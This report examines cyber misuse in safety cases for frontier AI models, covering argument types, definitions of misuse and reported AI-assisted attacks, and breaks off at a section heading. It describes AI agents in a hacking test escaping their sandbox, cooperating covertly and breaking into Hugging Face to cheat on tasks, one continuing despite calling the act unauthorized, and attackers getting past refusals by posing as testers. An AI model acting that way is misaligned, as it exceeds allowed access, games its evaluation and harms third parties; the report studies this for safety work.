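# Cyber misuse of AI models in safety cases: why it has priority, how well its risk is understood, and what would show that a model is incapable of it

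## What a safety case is, and what counts as cyber misuse

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of a system in a stated use is acceptable. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have taken an interest in them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One harm that a safety case for such a model must address is cyber misuse, in which a person uses an AI model to attack computer systems without authorisation or to prepare such an attack.

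*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following product design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led to the objection that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the system is considered unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. The paper also reports that critics think safety cases create false confidence,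 and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

### Claim, argument, evidence, defeater

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example safety case for cyber risk, built from four kinds of part. A simplified version is enough to show what each part does.

Suppose a developer makes the *claim* that its model cannot help a data analyst with no security training find weaknesses in the computers of a power grid. Nobody can test that on a real grid, so the developer gives the model practice problems and finds that it scores no higher than a person with one to three years of security experience. That score is the *evidence*. The *argument*, which links the evidence to the claim, is that the problems resemble the real work closely enough that a model which does poorly on them would also do poorly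 on the grid. A *defeater* is a stated reason why the claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that staff under commercial pressure to release the model picked problems that it happens to be bad at. The developer can answer this by having outsiders validate the choice of problems.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, because a test result can seem to support a claim without explanation. Feakins and colleagues find this omission in the cyber template. Its claim that the model poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, with no argument to explain why such plans would make the claim true.

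A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which it holds. The scope is fairly stable for a railway signal but less so for an AI system. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers discover what a large model can do only after they have trained it, and its risks change again when users train it further or build new software around it. Buhl and colleagues sketch one way to handle this, in which the developer allows in advance for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and surrounding software, and writes a new safety case once that allowance runs out.

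### Four kinds of argument, and what is special about inability

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that a developer could offer into four types:

- **Inability:** the model is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the model cannot cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
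- **Deference:** AI advisers whose judgement is at least as credible as that of human decision-makers assert that the model is safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful.

An inability argument has to hold with every safeguard removed. Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to imagine the model on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, or with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) published for anyone to download. The model must fail the test tasks even after the testers have trained it specifically to pass them. A model's refusals are therefore no evidence of inability, because a model that turns down every request for help with an attack may be unable to help or merely unwilling, and a determined user can often overcome unwillingness.

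Refusals do count in a safeguards argument, which holds that a capable model is acceptable because refusals, monitoring and access limits keep misuse low. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, this argument falls under two categories, with monitoring under control and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) under trustworthiness. Developers end up needing such arguments because, as *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* from the British government's AI Security Institute explains, confidence in a model's inability should fall as its test results approach a danger threshold.

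An argument from inability covers both misuse and harm that the model itself might pursue, because it does not depend on who wants the harm done. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies this reasoning to a model that might act against its developer's wishes: if the model could not cause severe harm even when trying, its aims do not matter much, and similar capability tests can show that it could not. Once a model is capable, the developer needs one argument about the people who use it and another about the model's own behaviour.

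### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what the system's owner has not allowed, such as reading private data or stopping a service. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. Discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and Goemans and colleagues give each its own set of test tasks. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it.

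An intrusion usually involves more than exploiting one flaw. The attacker typically studies the target, gains a foothold on one machine, obtains wider permissions there, collects passwords and other credentials, and uses them to reach more machines. The attacker then pursues the final goal, such as copying data or shutting something down. Skill at one of these stages does not guarantee the ability to carry out the whole sequence.

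Testers mainly use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) and cyber ranges. In a CTF, a person or model has to recover a hidden string of characters, the flag, from a target system. Marking is automatic because the flag is either right or wrong. A cyber range is a simulated network on which someone can attempt an attack of many steps without harming anybody. Goemans and colleagues point out that testers can usually turn even a complicated range exercise into a CTF.

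### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of cyber misuse given above requires a person, an attack or preparation for one, and the absence of permission from the target's owner. It deliberately leaves out malice. Goemans and colleagues use a definition from the US standards institute NIST, under which a cyberattack is a "malicious activity" against information systems or the information in them. That definition works for ordinary criminals, but it makes the label depend on motives, which are hard to establish and sometimes irrelevant.

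A criminal who asks a model for a phishing email, a message meant to trick its reader into giving up a password, is misusing the model even before touching any computer system, because the request prepares an attack. The request may add little to the world's risk, since the criminal could have written the email unaided or copied one. Misuse can therefore involve hardly any uplift, which is what the model adds to the attacker's skill, speed or number of attacks.

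Security testers attack systems with the owner's consent, under a contract that lists which systems they may attack. If a tester uses a model to attack a machine the contract doesn't cover, this report counts it as misuse, even if the tester means no harm, because the machine's owner never consented. A definition that required malice might not count it. The model's developer may be unable to tell that this has happened, because the tester's prompts can look the same whether or not the contract covers the machine.

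The same difficulty arises when a defender and an attacker send identical requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Its staff first tried to use commercial AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions of the intruder, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Its requests were not misuse, though the same text from a person planning a break-in would have been. The number of blocked requests therefore doesn't measure how much misuse a developer has prevented. To work that out, the developer also has to know something about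 who is asking. OpenAI (2026) later put Hugging Face on a list of vetted users for this kind of work.

In the last case with a human attacker, a stranger downloads a model's weights, trains the refusals out of it and uses it to break into a company. This is misuse, even though the developer has no account to close and no log to read. Removing the refusals is not itself an attack, but it counts as preparation if the person does it in order to carry one out. A safety case for a model with published weights has to include such strangers from the start. Goemans and colleagues observe that nobody can effectively take a model offline once others have copied it, and that the developer must therefore look further ahead. An inability argument already assumes almost the same conditions, with no monitoring, no refusals and extra training.

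### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder at Hugging Face was a large group of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. No person had sent them there. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. It had removed the safeguards used in its released products so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on such tasks began to look for the answers elsewhere.

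From 8 July, agents used a zero-day to escape their isolated test environment and reach the internet, where they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged help on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

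The agents gained nothing by this. Most of them already had the right flag by cheating, but they had concluded from public material about the test that the marking also checked how a flag was obtained, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. It supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or one with downloadable weights, which would have made this a case of misuse. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and announced the connection on 21 July. For five days, the best-informed public account wrongly classed the break-in as misuse, so there is reason for some caution about any count of AI attacks based only on victims' reports.

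Under the definition used here, the intrusion was not misuse. OpenAI's staff told the models to carry out attacks, but permitted them to target only practice systems inside the test. The case closely resembles that of the tester who exceeds a contract, except that here the software went out of bounds. Running such a test without safeguards may well have been careless, but that does not mean OpenAI used the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI treats the episode as misalignment, meaning that the models acted against what their developer intended.

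It is harder to say how much the agents "knew". In extracts from their written reasoning that OpenAI published in late August, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others called it unethical and withdrew. These extracts cast doubt on a late-July Fortune (2026) heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", at least for some of the agents. Such text is imperfect evidence of what drives a model, but the classification does not depend on it, because no person targeted Hugging Face and Hugging Face had not given permission.

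### Where the misuse claim stops

A claim about misuse has to cover the phishing email, the tester who goes outside the contract, the attacker whose request looks like a defender's, and the stranger with the modified weights. The Hugging Face intrusion needs a separate claim about the model's own conduct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes a similar distinction. It defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly causing harm against that intent. It calls for a structured safety argument for each. Some cases will involve both. If a criminal sets agents on one company and they break into two more along the way, it seems right to count the whole incident as misuse, because a person started an unauthorised attack. If the original job was lawful, the break-in belongs under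 the model's conduct.

Establishing one claim does not establish the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that future, more general AI systems would still pose a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if they were aligned with human goals, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. Conversely, safeguards built for customers have no effect when they are switched off. The July test ran without the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. When OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, adding them could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

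Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment and neglecting the rest of a system's life. A safety case written only for public release would have had no reason to cover the model that did most of the damage, because that model was never going to be released. Clymer and colleagues' approach would cover such a model, because they include internal deployment among the decisions that a safety case should inform.

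In 2024, Goemans and colleagues left attacks by AI systems acting on their own for later research, calling the capability "speculative at this stage". The capability is no longer speculative, and this affects the misuse claim even though the intrusion itself falls outside that claim. OpenAI concluded within days that the hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. A person who obtained a comparable model could deliberately point it at a target, and its developer could hardly argue that the model was unable to help.

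## Why cyber misuse is treated as a near-term priority

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists cyber misuse first among six risk domains, though it does not call the order a ranking. The others are dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. In choosing what to study, the institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI particularly worsens it, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to deliver the remedy. On cyber misuse, it warns of a possible "exponential increase in the rate and sophistication of cyberattacks".

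Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks in their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. The cyber offence category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model could contribute to these by lowering the barrier to entry for attackers or by increasing the scale and severity of their attacks. Both bodies place cyber misuse in a small group of top risks, but neither ranks the risks within that group.

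Neither document argues at length for urgency. The case can be put together from their stated grounds and from what cyber agencies have reported since, and it has five premises:

1. Attackers already use AI models.
2. Models supply labour or skill that attackers lack.
3. An attack needs no laboratory and no rare material.
4. The possible damage is large.
5. A developer's choices affect the outcome.

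Cyber misuse is a near-term harm because people already use models for it, the models give useful help, and attackers face no physical obstacles. It is a priority because the harm is large. It belongs in a safety case because developers' decisions affect it, and an argument about a harm that a developer can't affect would be of little use to that developer.

### What attackers have done with models

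In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that it described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences.

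Anthropic could read the prompts and replies, so it had better evidence of the model's role than a victim could have. But outsiders have to take much of the account on trust, because the company did not publish the technical traces other defenders would need to check it. The account also suggests the operation was not fully automated, because the operators had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as a secret find.

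ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) gives two more cases. The security company CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. Ukrainian authorities found that LameHug, malware linked to the Russian group APT28, used a language model to generate its attack commands. In a 2025 alert, they identified the model as a version of Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download.

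By late 2026, the reports were about many attackers at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that handles cyber defence, described the change on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, a kind of software that security firms first built for penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises an attack on it. The framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools, so that the model can plan a step, read the result and adapt the next attempt.

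ARTEX is the framework that has drawn most attention. The FBI said in a notice on 13 November that various malicious actors had used it against organisations around the world since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). Infrawatch, a security intelligence firm, counted 8,105 machines running ARTEX or similar software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those machines presumably belong to honest testers, so the count is a better measure of how far the software has spread than of how many attackers use it.

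### Three attacks on governments

The European Commission, the EU's executive, detected an intrusion on 22 October 2026 and confirmed four days later that it was an attack. It told the public on 19 November, after the news outlet Politico had first reported the story. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available AI tool. He did not name the tool or the attackers, and he knew of no ransom demand. The Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, the disruption lasted about ten days and mainly hit internal personnel systems, including those for salary information, leave and medical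 expenses.

Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole". That wording does not rule out a breach affecting some of them, and Politico reported that the attack may have exposed large amounts of personal data.

The British case came a month later. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an incident on the night of 26 November and took a range of services offline. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack, as Pylas (2026) reports in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. The department had no evidence that personal details were compromised, and payments continued. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack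 Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the government had not identified the tools, and cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

On the same day, the Canadian government announced that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks. On 25 November, its foreign ministry had discovered a breach in an online system that issues export permits. The ministry shut the system down and restored it on 28 November. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) quotes the foreign minister as saying that the activity "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threats using AI-enabled tools". The government did not name an attacker, say whether anyone had taken information, or link the breach to the British or European attacks.

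All three governments have shown that something broke into or disrupted their systems, since the services visibly went down. The public has only their word that AI was involved, because none of them has released the records on which its investigators based that conclusion. The Commission's statement is the firmest of the three, and it has some support from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for EU institutions. In early November, CERT-EU warned that it had seen AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects, "highly likely" involving ARTEX. The specific claim that ARTEX hit the Commission comes from an unnamed EU official who spoke to Politico.

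The individual attributions may be wrong. Victims can guess wrong, as Hugging Face did in July. Burnham made his statement while calling for international AI safeguards, so the incident supported his case, though that isn't evidence that he was wrong. An organisation may also find it less embarrassing to blame a new technology than to admit that attackers got in through an old password. The evidence that attackers use models in general is much stronger. It comes from agencies in several countries, private security firms and a developer that read its own logs, and it doesn't depend on any one of these three attacks.

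Nobody has publicly named the model used in the attacks on the Commission, the British department and the Canadian ministry, which drew the most press coverage to AI cyber misuse. Even proof that the attackers ran ARTEX would not identify the model, because the framework can work with different language models. Claude has been publicly identified as the model used in the GTG-1002 campaign, and Qwen as the one used in LameHug.

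Press coverage sometimes groups AI-enabled cyberattacks with incidents that have no reported link to AI. Outlook India's *AI Used In Cyberattack On European Commission, EU Confirms* lists the Commission's case alongside attacks on French supermarket refrigerators, US water treatment plants, ships and the Los Angeles transit system, but does not report any role for AI in those attacks. In Belgium, where supermarket refrigerators also failed, investigators have not established that a cyberattack was the cause. Incidents like these are relevant to how vulnerable societies are, but it would be a mistake to count them as misuse of a model.

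### Labour, and perhaps skill

A model can do work that attackers could do themselves but have no time for, which lets existing groups carry out more attacks. It can also do work that they do not know how to do, which lets new people become attackers or existing attackers take on harder targets.

There is good evidence that AI reduces the labour that cyberattacks require. Vapor Panda's reported campaign targeted an average of about 18 organisations a day, and at least 14 countries in total, although not every target was necessarily compromised. The NCSC's account of the recent wave stresses speed, scale, persistence and low cost. Its annual review had already made the same point. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient.

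It is harder to judge whether models add skill. The NCSC says that the tools the agents run offer nothing that a typical attacker could not already get, but this is about access to tools rather than the skill to use them. A novice may be able to download a professional tool without knowing how to use it, and an agent that operates the tool supplies that missing skill. Official statements differ on whether this is happening on any scale. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, tied the danger to AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In its 2025 assessment, the agency expected criminals to build AI into services they sell, and so to give novices uplift, according to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*.

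EUobserver's *Criminals using AI to industrialise cyberattacks in EU* (2025) makes a stronger claim about how much AI helps novices. It covers a study by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of nearly 5,000 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, and says that language models now handle tasks that once required specialised knowledge. It also quotes a lawyer who says that anyone who buys the right tool can launch ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay, without any expertise. The lawyer's point is weaker evidence than it looks, because criminals could rent ready-made ransomware long before language models were useful. ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU* describes more modest effects from the same study, reporting that attackers mostly used consumer AI products to enhance operations they were already running.

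The AI Security Institute's agenda treats how much models help less skilled people as an open question, and proposes studies comparing those who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. Until such studies establish the size of the effect, the safest premise is the weaker one, that models supply labour, which is enough to justify giving cyber misuse priority.

### Old weaknesses and older tools

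The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited in autumn 2026 were new, so the trouble may lie with the organisations that left them open. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the agency's guidance mentions leaked or default passwords, poorly protected interfaces between programs, and carelessly configured systems. Most of the weaknesses were not published software flaws that a vendor's update would fix.

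In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that the most significant development would be AI help with finding flaws and writing exploits for them. It correctly predicted that attacks on neglected systems would grow, but attackers have apparently done well with slightly less advanced help than it expected.

The NCSC's annual review for 2026, also published as *State of the Cyber Nation*, supports the view that basic failures matter most. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with an application exposed to the public, a phishing message, the misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. None of these is specific to AI. Richard Horne, who heads the agency, says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that AI has not "invented new ways to attack us". He still expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, because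 attackers can now find long-tolerated vulnerabilities and exploit them on a scale that was once unimaginable.

Horne's two statements are consistent. Many poorly defended systems survived for so long because skilled attackers have limited time, and most small organisations weren't worth that time. Cheap AI labour removes this protection even if the weaknesses stay the same, so a twenty-year-old weakness can pose a new danger.

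Attackers have used automation for decades, including programs that scan the internet for known flaws, and the current frameworks still run conventional tools. But a scanner only follows a fixed list. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the NCSC guidance, the new frameworks let a model examine results and adapt later attempts, which a person used to do between tools. The published record doesn't show how much this adds to a competent group's output, since no agency has compared similar attackers with and without a model.

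Someone who accepts the points above could still argue that the money should go on passwords, updates and monitoring, which are the most direct answer to the current attacks. The NCSC broadly agrees, and its advice to organisations consists largely of such measures. But organisations have had this advice for many years, and the attacks succeed because many did not follow it. Improving maintenance is slow, and it does not eliminate the model's contribution to attacks.

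### No laboratory, and a head start for the attacker

To attack computers with a model, a person needs a computer, an internet connection, a framework and access to the model. None of these requires a licence or a specialist supplier, which sets cyberattacks apart from biological weapons. The framework is free and hard to withdraw. ARTEX's original repository disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but modified copies stayed online. CERT-EU expects this availability to produce "more frequent, faster, and more scalable automated attacks", according to an assessment quoted in Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026).

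The premise is true but easy to overstate, because cyberattacks have obstacles of their own. The target may have no weakness the attacker can exploit, a security team may notice the intrusion and stop it, and a criminal still has to turn access into money. Models help more with some of these obstacles than with others.

Defenders don't need a laboratory either. They can use a model to look for flaws in their own systems, and they have the advantage of knowing those systems and being able to inspect them openly. In the long run, this might offset or even outweigh the attackers' gain. The AI Security Institute's agenda lists the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

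The argument for near-term priority requires only that attackers be quicker at first, and there is some evidence that they are. An attacker can try a new model the day it appears and loses little if it fails. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and install it on machines in use. The NCSC believes that AI-based defence will eventually be the best answer, but says that such programmes will take time to mature. Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. Releasing fixes too quickly can also cause disruption. Outlook India reports that technology experts attributed a several-hour halt in flights across the United States, and outages in banking and Microsoft applications, to rushed fixes for newly discovered flaws.

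### How large the damage could be

Recent cyberattacks on British companies show how much harm a successful attack can do. In 2025 one cost the retailer Co-op £206 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025). Another stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover, and its effects through the company's suppliers were large enough that the national statistics office mentioned them when explaining a fall in the country's output. There is no public report of AI being used in either attack, but a model that made such attacks more common would do great damage even if it never produced a new kind of attack.

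The attacks that governments do blame on AI have been milder so far. Commission staff lost access to personnel systems for days. British claimants could not use some online services, though the department said it would not penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. Canada's permit system was back within about three days. It handles permits for goods that include nuclear reactors (The Irish Times, *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026), so the theft of its contents might matter far more than the interruption. Nobody has said whether anything was stolen.

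National statistics do not help much in estimating how much AI contributes to cyberattacks. Between September 2025 and August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of which it classed as nationally significant. For the previous year, HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) gives 204 nationally significant incidents out of 429. The figures fell while attackers were taking up AI, but the agency may not have counted incidents the same way in both years. The later count also ends on 31 August, just before the rise that the agency reported in November.

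The largest harms are still forecasts. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency has intelligence that the public lacks, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but it also has an interest in persuading organisations to spend more on security.

Much cyber damage is recoverable. Staff restore systems from backups, insurers pay, and financial losses from fraud are not deadly. Many incidents have very little effect. According to ENISA, only 2 per cent of attacks by politically motivated hackers disrupted a service. This is the best reason to rank cyber misuse below a risk such as an engineered pandemic when ranking by worst possible outcome.

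The objection is weaker against treating cyber misuse as a near-term priority. Some losses are permanent, because no backup can make a stolen medical record secret again. Others happen while systems are down, as when a hospital cannot treat a patient that night. Recovery also depends on specialists, who can help only so many victims at once. Companies have recovered from attacks that came one at a time, but that is limited evidence of what would happen if cheap automation led to hundreds at the same time. No attack so far has tested this, so the concern still rests on reasoning.

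### What a developer can change

Even if attackers use models, the models help them and the damage may be great, the developer of a particular model may be unable to do anything about it. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to the availability of frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models have downloadable weights, while illegal API resellers sell access to a model on another company's servers without that company's permission.

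The GTG-1002 attackers were Anthropic's own customers, so when Anthropic noticed their activity, it was able to investigate, close their accounts and warn the affected organisations. By then, the group had already broken into some of its targets, so detection limited the harm but did not prevent it. The model had earlier failed to refuse the operators' requests when they posed as security testers.

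Resellers weaken this control but do not necessarily end it. If the resold model is commercial, requests to it still pass through the developer's servers, where monitoring can in principle detect them. However, the developer sees the reseller's accounts and may not know who is using them. The NCSC has not said how much of the recent wave came through resellers, or which companies' models were involved.

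Once weights are public, the developer has no such control, so the decision that matters is its one-time choice of whether to publish them. ITPro's coverage of the annual review reports that Russian actors take open models and retrain them for their own intelligence needs.

This gives the sceptic a good argument about the newest closed models. If a free model is good enough to try leaked passwords on ten thousand systems, refusing to let a better model do it protects hardly anyone, because the attacker uses the free one. The closed model contributes only what it can do beyond the best available substitute, which may be close to nothing on easy targets. The AI Security Institute's criteria strengthen this argument, since they favour risks that the most advanced capabilities make particularly worse, and the wave that the NCSC describes does not obviously need advanced capabilities.

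The difference should be larger on well-defended targets. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated, hardened network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports the NCSC's warning that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. In December 2026 an attacker could not count on getting that ability from a cheap open model, so the developer's decisions about access and safeguards would make a difference.

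The effect may be temporary, because open models are improving too. A delay is still useful, but mainly if defenders use it to repair systems before the ability becomes common. The attacks of autumn 2026 are therefore stronger evidence for treating cyber misuse as an urgent public problem than for blaming it on the most capable closed models. Those models are an urgent concern mainly because they could be used against targets that have so far been too hard to attack, and a developer that wants to dismiss this concern has to show that its model is incapable of this.

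## How well the risk is understood beside other AI harms

To show that a model is incapable of a harm, a developer has to know what the harm requires. Goemans and colleagues gave their understanding of the risk as one reason for writing their safety case template about cyberattacks. In 2024 they called the near-term risk "relatively established" and claimed a "relatively developed understanding of risk models", which are scenarios that name an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target.

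Both claims are comparative, so they could be true simply because people understand other AI harms very badly. They also don't specify what it means to understand a risk. An insurer who can price the risk of an attack understands it differently from a tester who can reproduce the attack on a practice machine. Understanding a risk involves at least five separate questions, and cyber misuse is better understood on some of them than on others.

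The table compares cyber misuse with three other harms: biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. The answers are rough judgements based mainly on the evidence reviewed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had guidance from more than 100 experts. That review stops at the end of November 2025, so the answers also take account of later events.

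| | Cyber misuse | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control | Large-scale persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there past incidents? | Many, but the model's share in them is unclear | Bengio and colleagues cite none | Temporary failures of control in 2026 | Some, with little sign of wide effect |
| Are the routes to harm known? | Yes for familiar kinds of attack | In outline; experts dispute which steps matter most | Experts disagree | Partly |
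| Can testers measure the ability safely? | Mostly, if the test is well isolated | Only through harmless substitutes | Partly; models may recognise a test | Yes for modest changes of opinion |
| Do test results predict real harm? | Partly | Poorly, on the best public evidence | Unknown | Unclear |
| Can anyone estimate the expected damage? | Roughly for common attacks, not for rare severe ones | No | No | No |

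### Many incidents, unclear causes

Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their cyber operations. They could not establish whether this has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

One assessment judged how far AI had contributed to the trend in each main type of cyber threat between 2024 and 2025. It concluded that AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, the synthetic voices and videos that impostors use. AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords appeared limited and probably secondary to other causes, even though ten major ransomware families had taken 92.7 per cent more data. The assessment reached a similar conclusion about the development of new exploits, and could not determine whether models had enabled attackers to carry out substantial attacks beyond their own skill.

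A steep rise in reported attacks is weak evidence that AI is contributing to them. The rise could also come from something unrelated, or from defenders detecting more of the attacks that were already happening, and incident reports seldom contain enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

The public record is also incomplete and probably skewed. Much of the evidence comes from developers monitoring their own services, so it probably overrepresents users of closed models and underrepresents users of open ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a scientific statement, lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a priority, so its contributors presumably think there is too little of it now.

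Newer reports describe more incidents but don't establish whether AI caused them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describe an unusually high number of serious cyber risks and incidents in October 2026. They attribute the surge to AI finding software flaws and helping hackers exploit them. That may well be right, but a series of news stories provides no baseline for comparison.

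Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. That finding is now out of date, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July with no person directing them.

The other three harms are much less well documented. Bengio and colleagues cite no AI-assisted attack in their chapter on biological and chemical weapons, and infer the danger from what models can do in tests. An absence of AI-assisted attacks would not be very reassuring, because so few people attempt biological or chemical attacks at all.

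Developers who investigated influence campaigns that used AI found little sign that people widely shared the content, and AI-generated material makes up only about 1 per cent of what is flagged as misleading on social media.

The February review described loss of control as hypothetical. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These were real failures of control, but they were less severe than the scenario Bengio and colleagues describe, in which people cannot regain control or can do so only at extreme cost.

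### Routes to harm

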